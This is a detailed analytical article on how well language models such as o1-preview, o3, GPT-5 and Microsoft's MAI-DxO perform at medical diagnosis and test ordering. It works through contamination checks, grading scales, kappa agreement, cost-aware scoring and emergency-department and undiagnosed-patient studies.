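*ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes* gives results for GPT-4 on case reports from other sources. GPT-4's first ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 32 of 39 open-access reports (82%) and 11 of 13 others (85%), so free availability made no obvious difference. It did about equally well on reports from before 2021 (83%) and from 2022 (81%). It put the correct diagnosis first more often for the older reports (71% against 56%), but this difference could easily be chance (P = 0.54), as there were only 24 older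 and 16 newer reports.

These results are mildly reassuring about GPT-4. They are weaker evidence about o1-preview, a later model whose training data OpenAI hasn't described either.

### Cases that were never published

Another of the *Science* study's experiments used six "landmark" cases from a 1994 study of four diagnostic programs. Researchers have never released the cases publicly, so that neither people nor models can learn the answers in advance. Brodeur and colleagues took the results for GPT-4 and doctors on these cases from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomized trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues.

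Graders awarded points for up to three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The table gives the median and the middle half of the scores. The estimated leads come from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the medians.

| Who answered | Median score | Middle half of scores | o1-preview's estimated lead, in points (95% interval) | P |
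|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97% | 95–100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 82–97% | 4.4 (−19.0 to 27.7) | 0.7 |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 66–87% | 18.6 (−2.0 to 39.3) | 0.076 |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% | 63–84% | 20.2 (−0.4 to 40.9) | 0.055 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with six cases and one o1-preview answer to each. But the 97% is good evidence that the model can work through a diagnostic case it has not seen before. (Researchers had sent the cases to GPT-4 for the earlier trial, so OpenAI's systems had received the text, but there is no sign that the company trained on it.)

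The landmark cases don't measure how much memory contributed to o1-preview's 78.3% on the NEJM cases. GPT-4 scored 92% on the landmark cases but listed the exact diagnosis in only 64% of its NEJM cases, so the landmark test was probably easier, or at least gave more partial credit. A model could do very well on the landmark test and still have relied partly on memory for the harder NEJM cases.

In the CPC-Bench study, newer models also did about as well on cases too recent for them to have seen as on earlier ones. Buckley, Conci and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may include some of the cases and their answers, but they think this result reduces the concern. However, several of the models came out only a few months after the last case, so there can't have been many recent cases to check. Like the landmark cases, this check makes it less likely that high scores come mostly from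 memory, but it can't rule out that memory raised them by several points.

### The case for a prospective study

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI and machine learning at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the before-and-after test suggests contamination is unlikely but can't completely rule it out. "Unlikely" is a little too strong a conclusion to draw from this test alone, because it would usually miss a 10-point effect. The conclusion is more convincing when combined with the landmark cases and o1-preview's many failures on older cases, but mainly for large effects.

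Carneiro thinks the only way around the problem is a prospective study, in which researchers choose the model and then test it on new cases as they arise. If the model answers before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis, the answer can't be in its training data. Researchers also wouldn't need to know the model's exact cutoff or assume that older and newer cases were equally hard.

NEJM took about 11 months to publish the 34 newer cases, so collecting another 143 from NEJM alone would take nearly four years. OpenAI replaced o1-preview in far less time than that. A large hospital could provide 143 new patients much faster, but most of their cases would be less puzzling than the ones in NEJM.

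## Could the model choose the next test?

After each list of diagnoses, Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview in the same conversation, "What diagnostic tests would you order next given this differential?" In 87.5% of the cases they scored, the answer received the top grade. But the question set no limit on the number of tests and didn't mention cost, and some of the answers were very long. The result shows that the model usually thought of the right tests, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could choose them over others.

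### The scale and the results

Two physicians, presumably Kanjee and Rodman again, compared each plan with what the patient's doctors had done. They settled disagreements by discussion. The case counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in the *Science* paper.

| Score | Label | Meaning | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Exactly right | Nearly identical to the actual testing plan | 119 | 87.5% |
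| 1 | Helpful | Would have helped, or would have reached the diagnosis through a test the doctors didn't use | 15 | 11% |
| 0 | Unhelpful | Would not have helped | 2 | 1.5% |

The total is 136 cases rather than 143 because Brodeur and colleagues left out seven in which it made no sense to ask for a next test. Counting all seven as failures would only lower the share of plans with full marks from 87.5% to 83%. The 95% confidence interval for the 87.5% is about 81% to 92%.

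The model did better at this task than at naming the disease. Its list of diagnoses lacked the exact one in 31 of the 143 cases, and at least 24 of those 31 must be among the 136 cases with a scored plan. Only 17 plans received less than full marks, so in at least seven cases o1-preview proposed the right tests without having listed the right disease. This can happen because one test can often distinguish between several diseases, as when a doctor orders a biopsy to find out which tumor a mass is.

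The paper's main text gives no scores for GPT-4 or for doctors on this task, so it's hard to say how good 87.5% is. A competent internist might do as well on the same scale, especially if told to list as many tests as they liked.

### Why was κ only 0.26?

The two graders gave the same score to 113 of 130 plans (87%), yet κ was 0.26. They agreed slightly less often on the lists of diagnoses (84%), but κ was 0.66. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the low κ for the plans to "severe class imbalance", meaning that nearly all the plans received the same grade. They don't explain in the main text why the count covers 130 plans instead of 136.

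κ gives credit only for agreement beyond chance, and two graders who both give full marks almost every time will agree often by chance alone. Suppose that two graders each score 100 plans as either "full marks" or "less", and that they agree on 86. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Nearly all plans get full marks | Grades evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders give full marks | 83 | 43 |
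| Both give less | 3 | 43 |
| They disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| κ | 0.22 | 0.72 |

In the first column, each grader gives full marks to 90 of the 100 plans. By chance, they would both give full marks to 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both give less to 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82. They actually agree on 86, which is 4 more than chance out of a possible 18, so κ is 4/18. In the second column, they would agree on 50 by chance and again agree on 86, so κ is 36/50.

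*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked dogs' eyes and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), nearly always on "yes", but Cohen's κ was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the agreed grades were about half "yes" and half "no", with the same seven disagreements, κ rose to 0.77.

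But imbalance alone doesn't make κ low. The same examiners also passed about nine in ten of the right eyes, with a κ of 0.91. They agreed on six of the seven right eyes that either of them failed, but on only one of the eight such left eyes. So when agreement is high and κ is low, the graders have usually picked out different exceptions.

This seems to have happened with o1-preview's test plans. The published κ is linear-weighted, like the one for the diagnosis lists. With only two grades, as in the example above, the weighted and simple versions are the same. If all 17 disagreements were by one grade, the average gap between the graders was 17/130, or 0.13. A κ of 0.26 then means that the gap expected by chance was 0.13 / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.18. Each grader must then have marked down roughly one plan in ten, and both must have marked down the same plan only about two to four times.

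On this estimate, both graders independently gave full marks to about 110 of the 130 plans, or roughly 85%. The headline figure therefore doesn't depend much on how they settled their disagreements. The 11% and 1.5% are much less reliable, because the graders rarely agreed on which plans fell short. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes this "kappa paradox" for scales with several grades and recommends checking each grade separately. Brodeur and colleagues could do this with the scores they already have.

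Lopsided grades also make it hard to check an automatic grader. For a similar task in CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the test plans, and its scores matched 84% of 112 physician scores from an earlier study. Those 112 scores likely came from the o1-preview study. If they did, a grader that gave every plan full marks would probably have matched about as often.

### Three test plans

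The preprint includes one plan for each grade. Together they make the model look worse than it was, because 119 of the 136 plans received full marks, but they show what each grade could cover.

The plan for Case 18-2022 scored 2. The patient had low blood phosphate. The doctors first measured the share of phosphate the kidneys were excreting. It was 11.6%, and less than 5% is normal for someone with low blood phosphate. They then measured FGF23, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete phosphate, which was high. Some tumors produce this hormone, so the doctors looked for one with a gallium-68 dotatate PET-CT scan, which showed the strongest signal in the head of the left thigh bone.

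o1-preview's plan had all three steps, including the specific type of scan. This is an impressive answer, and a generalist who had never seen the disease could have learned a lot from it. But the plan had 14 entries. Among the other 11 were blood tests for celiac disease, three more kinds of scan, a genetic panel and a bone biopsy "if indicated".

"Nearly identical" is a strange description of that plan, because the doctors used each result to decide what to do next, while the model listed everything in one answer. The graders seem to have given full marks to a plan that contained the real one, whatever else it included. Buckley and colleagues made this an explicit rule for CPC-Bench, where a plan earns full marks if it matches the real plan "or is a superset of" it.

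In Case 3-2022, the diagnosis was Crohn's disease, an inflammatory disease of the gut, and the plan scored 1. o1-preview already gave Crohn's as the most likely diagnosis, but according to allenlimd it still listed more than 30 tests in eight categories. These included a bone marrow biopsy, tests for two uncommon bacterial infections (leptospirosis and ehrlichiosis) and a test for HLA-B27, a genetic marker associated with some inflammatory diseases. The plan also called for four specialist consultations. In allenlimd's view, the case shows that the scale can't penalize inappropriate tests.

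allenlimd is right about the scale. None of its three definitions mentions needless tests, so a grader has no clear reason to take off a point for the bone marrow biopsy. The case is weaker evidence that length earns points, the objection allenlimd also makes to the diagnosis score. A short plan with only the helpful tests would have received the same 1, and more than 30 tests were still not enough for a 2. Some of the extra tests may also have been reasonable. Drugs for Crohn's disease often suppress the immune system, so a doctor would want to rule out an infection before prescribing them. It is harder to see why a patient with suspected Crohn's would need a bone marrow biopsy at this stage.

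o1-preview's plan for Case 30-2023 listed 20 tests but omitted the one that mattered, blood ammonia, and it scored 0. The patient had encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function. The ammonia level was 90 micromoles per liter, against a normal range of 12 to 48, and later reached 107.

The model's list included a bone marrow biopsy, a skin biopsy, repeat biopsies of the gut, an echocardiogram, a brain MRI and lymphangiography (imaging of the lymph vessels). Following the whole plan would have put the patient through several invasive procedures without producing the key result. That result required only a blood sample, though staff had to take it without a tourniquet, keep it on ice and send it to the laboratory immediately. If the model had suggested only one useless blood test, it would also have scored 0, but the patient would have suffered far less harm.

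To its credit, o1-preview also sorted 14 of the 20 tests in this plan into first, second and third line without being asked. The first line was mostly blood and stool tests, and the repeat gut biopsies were in the third. A doctor might well work in that order. But the scale gave graders no way to reward a good order or penalize a bad one, so the 87.5% doesn't measure how well the model prioritizes tests, the skill that matters most when a patient can't have them all at once.

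### What would a cost-aware score need?

A worse plan can even score higher than a better one. A plan that would have reached the diagnosis through a different test scores 1, even if that test is cheaper or safer than the one the doctors used. A plan that includes the doctors' test and 20 others can score 2.

Brodeur and colleagues write that hospitals using such systems should monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as diagnostic accuracy. Their score for test plans measures none of the three. A simple first step would be to count the tests a plan adds as well as the ones it gets right. Buckley and colleagues already do this in another CPC-Bench task, where a model has to give the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Applied to test plans, their two measures would be

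recall = needed tests in the plan / all needed tests

precision = needed tests in the plan / all tests in the plan

If the needed tests in Case 18-2022 were just the three steps described above, o1-preview's recall was 100% (3/3) and its precision was 21% (3/14). The present scale gives credit for recall but has no penalty for low precision.

Precision treats all extra tests alike, though, and an unnecessary urine test does much less harm than an unnecessary biopsy. A better score would charge for each test:

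score = credit for reaching the diagnosis − λ × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the costs of the n tests in the plan, including money, risk, pain and delay, and λ is the number of points deducted per unit of cost. Suppose a blood test costs 1 unit, a biopsy costs 20, and λ is 0.01. A plan that earns 2 points with three blood tests scores 1.97 after costs, and adding two needless biopsies lowers that to 1.57. These numbers are invented, and doctors and patients would disagree about the real ones, but leaving costs out is the same as setting λ to zero.

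The harder problem is deciding which tests were needed. The published case concentrates on the tests that led to the diagnosis, but a careful doctor might have ordered others to rule out something dangerous. Physicians would have to judge each test by what was known at the time, preferably before they learned the diagnosis, because a test for leptospirosis looks more wasteful than it was once a grader knows that the patient had Crohn's disease.

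The score should also account for tests that become unnecessary. In Case 18-2022, a normal FGF23 level would have given the doctors good reason to cancel the search for a tumor. A model that answers only once can't change its plan this way. Researchers would have to give it results one at a time, as they do in some newer evaluations that charge a system for each test it orders.

Researchers could answer some of these questions from the existing plans, without a new experiment. They could count the tests in each of the 136 plans, report how many plans included a biopsy the patient didn't need, and regrade the plans using only the first three tests. They could also give a model the same cases and ask it for the single test it would order next.

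## Does success on published cases carry over to patients?

Some of the success carries over, but the model's lead over doctors shrinks. Given the hospital records of 76 emergency patients, OpenAI's o1, the successor to o1-preview, named an exact or very close diagnosis more often than either of two attending physicians. It led them by 12 and 17 percentage points when patients arrived, and by 3 and 12 points when they were admitted. In the rough comparison on NEJM cases, o1-preview led generalists who could use search by about 37 points.

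### What a published case supplies

Doctors do a lot of work to produce the findings in a Case Record. A doctor who sees an infected patch of skin has to think to ask about contact with fish or animals. In a published case, someone has usually asked already, and an editor has kept the answer because it mattered. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," says Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, in Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report.

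Brodeur and colleagues write that several of their benchmarks rely on clinicians to "clean up" the cases and on questions written for teaching, so these benchmarks may overstate how well a model would do with messier data. They also note that their study used only text, while a doctor can see how distressed a patient is and look at the scan itself.

Models have more trouble with images. Buckley and colleagues report that Dr. CaBot, the o3-based system that writes case discussions, correctly answered only 58 to 67% of multiple-choice questions about radiology images. It did better on images of skin (79%) and of tissue under the microscope (76%).

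Every published case also has a diagnosis to find. Many people who see a doctor have nothing seriously wrong, and the best response may be to wait. The 143 cases can't show whether o1-preview would recognize such a patient or name a disease anyway. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) notes the same limitation in a different test, which Microsoft's researchers built from NEJM cases. None of the patients was healthy or had a benign syndrome, so the researchers could not measure false positives.

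The diagnosis is also unusually likely to be a rare disease, or a common one in an unusual form. This affects which disease a good diagnostician should put first. For two competing diseases, Bayes' rule gives

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the findings are with one disease than with the other. Suppose that a patient's findings are 20 times likelier with a rare disease than with a common one. If the two diseases appear equally often in a series of puzzles, the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the rare one. In a clinic where the common disease is 1,000 times as frequent, the odds are 50 to 1 against it. These numbers are invented, but the same answer really can be right in NEJM and wrong in a clinic. The prompt for o1-preview explained how clinicopathological conferences work, which gave the model good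 reason to expect something unusual.

### Findings revealed one step at a time

CPC-Bench, the benchmark that Buckley and colleagues built from the Case Records, includes a task that reveals each of 377 cases in stages. The model received one clinical event at a time, for up to five rounds, and had to produce a new list of ten diagnoses after each round.

| | Correct diagnosis on the list after the first event | Gain by the fifth event |
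|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27% (95% interval 23–32%) | 28 points (20–35) |
| GPT-4o | 24% (20–29%) | 15 points (9–22) |

o3 reached about 55% by the fifth event, compared with 84% when it read the whole presentation. The average case has about eight events, which probably explains part of the difference.

The 27% isn't necessarily a poor result, because the first event may be little more than a few weeks of vague symptoms, and no doctor could confidently diagnose a rare disease from that. Buckley and colleagues didn't give doctors this task, so there is no human score to compare it with. But the result does show how much a high score on complete cases depends on findings that doctors had already gathered.

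The two models also performed almost equally well after the first event, and most of o3's advantage appeared later. A test that starts with the complete presentation may therefore show a large gap between two models that would be about equally useful at a patient's first visit.

In another CPC-Bench task, the researchers removed only the normal findings. A normal finding, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, is a clue because it shows what a doctor thought to check. Without these findings, the models put the correct diagnosis first about 2 to 3 percentage points less often on average. This small drop suggests that the models rely mostly on abnormal findings.

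An ordinary chart also contains things a published case leaves out, such as old complaints, copied notes and slightly abnormal results that mean nothing. Neither task adds such material, so the small loss doesn't show that a model can pick out the important findings from a cluttered record.

### Findings that must be requested and paid for

Nori and colleagues turned 304 NEJM cases published from 2017 to 2025 into a test in which the model must investigate each case itself. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

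A second language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case and releases only the information the first model requests. It rejects vague requests such as "blood work" but returns a result for a specific test such as a complete blood count. If the published case doesn't include a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the first model was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

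Each round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and each test has a price based on a large US health system's 2023 list. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 requires the right core disease, with at most a minor detail missing or slightly wrong, whereas an answer can score 4 on the Bond scale without naming the patient's disease. Adding an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one lowers the score to 3, so the model can't gain from giving a long list.

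In the 2025 version, 21 generalists from the US and the UK attempted the 56 most recent cases and were correct 19.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2,963. OpenAI's o3, with a simple prompt, was correct in 78.6% of all 304 cases, but at an average cost of $7,850. The comparison was unfair to the doctors, who weren't allowed to look anything up because they might have found the published cases.

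Microsoft also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks the tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to tests that aren't worth their cost, and the last checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. By itself, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other tests at a total cost of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

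Microsoft AI announced newer results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) on 22 October 2026, when *Science* published the study. This time, one group of doctors could use reference material. The figures below come from *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜.

| NEJM cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | about 22% | not given |
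| Doctors with references | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO using GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The doctors did much better with references, but still solved fewer than half as many cases as MAI-DxO. GPT-5 alone was only 4.3 points behind MAI-DxO, so nearly all of the system's lead came from the underlying model, and the five-doctor arrangement mostly saved money.

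News reports combined the accuracy of one version of Microsoft's system with the lower cost of another. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), for example, reports 83% accuracy and Microsoft's estimate that the system costs a half or even a third as much as the doctors. But the version that scored 83.2% cost more than the doctors with references, and the version that cost about half as much scored 80.9%.

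In Microsoft's version, where o3 had to find everything out for itself, it got 78.6% of these cases right with a single answer. On CPC-Bench, where it read the whole presentation, it put the correct diagnosis first in only 60%. The most likely reason is that the printed presentation stops before the test that settles the diagnosis, while in Microsoft's version a model that thinks of the right biopsy can order it and read the result. Because access to those results helps the model, its scores on Microsoft's version shouldn't be read as NEJM scores under harder conditions.

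Microsoft's benchmark is still much better evidence that a model can choose diagnostic tests than o1-preview's test plans are, because the model has to use each result to decide on the next step and is penalized for needless tests. But Microsoft designed both the benchmark and the system that did best on it, and the comparison included no specialists, who often take over such patients.

Microsoft's researchers also tested MAI-DxO on 325 emergency cases from the MIMIC-IV-ED database, which IT之家 describes as common presentations. MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of them and doctors in about 47%. The doctors did better than on the NEJM cases, and the gap between them and MAI-DxO fell from 47 percentage points to 33. This partly addresses the worry that the system works only on rare diseases. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out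 that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients.

### Records from an emergency department

The last experiment in Brodeur and colleagues' study used unedited records from real patients. The researchers selected 76 patients at random from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At each of three points, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses based on the record as it then stood. Two other attending physicians graded the lists on the Bond scale without knowing which physician or model had written them.

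The table gives the exact-or-very-close rate, with the number of patients calculated from the percentages.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model still came out ahead when the records were messy and the patients were selected at random rather than for being instructive. Both conditions matter equally, and they make this result a better guide to ordinary hospital work than anything in the NEJM experiment.

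The model's lead over the physicians was largest at triage, where there was least to read. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 was ahead of the better physician by just two patients. The two physicians were nine points apart at the last two stages, so a different pair could have changed the comparison considerably. The graders also gave the same score to only 54% of the lists (κ = 0.51), compared with 84% for o1-preview's lists on the NEJM cases.

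According to Smithsonian Magazine, Adam Rodman told NPR, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." (The magazine says the model was a preview version of o1, but the *Science* paper names o1 itself for this experiment.) This is fair if "diagnoses" means lists of possible diagnoses based on written notes. Nurses and doctors had talked to the patients and decided what to write down, and by the time of admission the record presumably included the emergency doctor's own assessment. The two physicians also had only the text, which may have hurt them more than the model because doctors are used to examining the patient.

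The sample probably left out people whom the emergency department examined and sent home. These patients are the easiest to overdiagnose, and a false alarm would harm them most. The percentages at admission fit a total of 76 patients, so every patient in the experiment seems to have been admitted.

The emergency room patients, whom the editor's summary in *Science* calls "brand-new", were new to the model. But the hospital had already treated them, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains in describing one with lupus, so the model's answers could not help or harm anyone. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with who needs care first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next.

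### Patients whose doctors had no answer

Published cases have a confirmed diagnosis, but some patients go for years without one. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a research program of the US National Institutes of Health, accepts people who remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. Buckley and colleagues ran Dr. CaBot on the newer GPT-5.4 this time and gave it doctors' referral letters for 72 such patients. A genetic counselor then compared its answers with the network's conclusions.

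According to the paper's results section, CaBot named the correct broad category of disease in 50 of the 72 cases (69%) and the specific disease or gene in 46. The abstract describes the 50 as cases in which CaBot identified the "working diagnosis."

Many of the letters seem to have already mentioned the diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues report separate results for 26 that didn't, and subtracting those gives the last row of the table.

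| Referral letters | Correct broad category | Specific disease or gene named | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 50 (69%) | 46 (64%) | 35 (49%) |
| 26 that did not mention the diagnosis | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) | 6 (23%) |
| The other 46 | 40 (87%) | 38 (83%) | 29 (63%) |

Picking out the right suggestion from a long letter is useful, but thinking of a disease the referring doctor never mentioned is a different skill. The 31% is the better estimate of how often CaBot can do that, though with only 26 letters the true figure could be anywhere from about 14% to 52%.

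Even so, naming the disease in eight of those 26 cases is remarkable, because the patients' own doctors had run out of ideas. A wrong suggestion also does less harm here than in an emergency department, provided someone checks it before acting on it.

The answers CaBot was graded against were less certain than those in NEJM. The network had reached a diagnosis for only 26 of the 72 patients (a different group from the 26 letters above). For the other 46, it had a leading hypothesis based on reviewing the records. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 33 of those 46 cases, compared with 13 of the 26 diagnosed ones. It therefore did better on the unconfirmed cases, where agreeing with an expert's hypothesis is weaker evidence of accuracy than matching a confirmed diagnosis.

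### Twenty-one models that failed at differential diagnosis

A study published in the same month as the o1-preview paper seems to contradict it. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including o1 and GPT-5, and found that the models did worst at differential diagnosis. The Mass General Brigham article is about this study, although the paper's main text describes failure rates "often exceeding 0.80", not above 80% for every model.

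The models worked through 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case starts with the history, examination and laboratory results, followed by questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Questions can have more than one correct option, and a model passed only if it selected all of the correct options and no wrong ones.

This rule explains much of the failure rate. Suppose that a question has n options and a model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the rest. Then

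failure rate = 1 − qⁿ

With ten options and q = 0.85, a model would judge 85% of the options correctly but fail about 80% of the questions. Real errors aren't independent, and ten options is only an example, but long questions will tend to produce low scores under such a rule.

Rao and colleagues' other figures suggest that something like this happened. The models' overall accuracy was between 81 and 90%, and in a regression, accuracy on differential questions was only about 8 points lower than on a reference group of questions. Those results are hard to reconcile with failure rates above 80% unless the accuracy measure gave partial credit.

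Under Rao and colleagues' rule, one debatable option counts as much as a missed heart attack. The Bond scale has the opposite bias, because a single correct entry is enough for full marks. Neither score measures a whole differential diagnosis well.

Other choices in the study probably lowered the scores. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off. One medical student graded each response by matching its free text to the options in the answer key. The models that Rao and colleagues classed as reasoning models still did better than the others, scoring 0.76 against 0.67 on an overall index from 0 to 1. This agrees with the general direction of the o1-preview results.

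Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails a question whether it selects too few options or too many. The study also didn't test doctors, and the researchers say it wasn't designed to compare them with models. An attending physician might fail many of the same questions.

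As in the step-by-step results, the study's models did worst at the start, when listing possible diagnoses, and best on the final diagnosis, after more of the case had emerged. o3 likewise had the right disease on its list far less often after the first event than after the fifth. In the emergency department, o1 also did worst at triage, but the doctors had even more trouble at that stage, so a model can be most useful early on even if it is least reliable then.

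### Studies with patients

By late 2026, a few research teams had begun to involve patients directly. On 9 October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess announced the results of a feasibility study with Google's AMIE. According to 字母榜, 98 patients described their symptoms and history in a text chat with AMIE at home, then attended an outpatient appointment. A doctor supervised every chat live, and the doctor at the appointment could read the transcript or a summary beforehand.

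In this design, the system has to get the history from the patient, so it loses the most important aid in a published case, a history that is already written out. Patients forget things, misunderstand questions and mention the important symptom last. But a feasibility study mainly tests whether the arrangement is workable, and 98 patients are far too few to show that it prevents missed diagnoses.

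Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO in the emergency department's waiting room at the same hospital. Patients will answer the system's questions directly, and researchers will compare its assessments of who needs care most urgently with doctors' independent assessments. Triage is closer to the decisions emergency doctors have to make than listing five diseases. The comparison will measure how closely the system agrees with doctors, but researchers would also have to follow what happens to the patients to learn which was right when they disagree. As of 27 October, the partners had not published any clinical results.

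Hospitals can use similar models before those results are in. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect patient information from Epic, a widely used records system, to ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians can use it to review a patient's test results and medication changes, and can check its answers against the original record.
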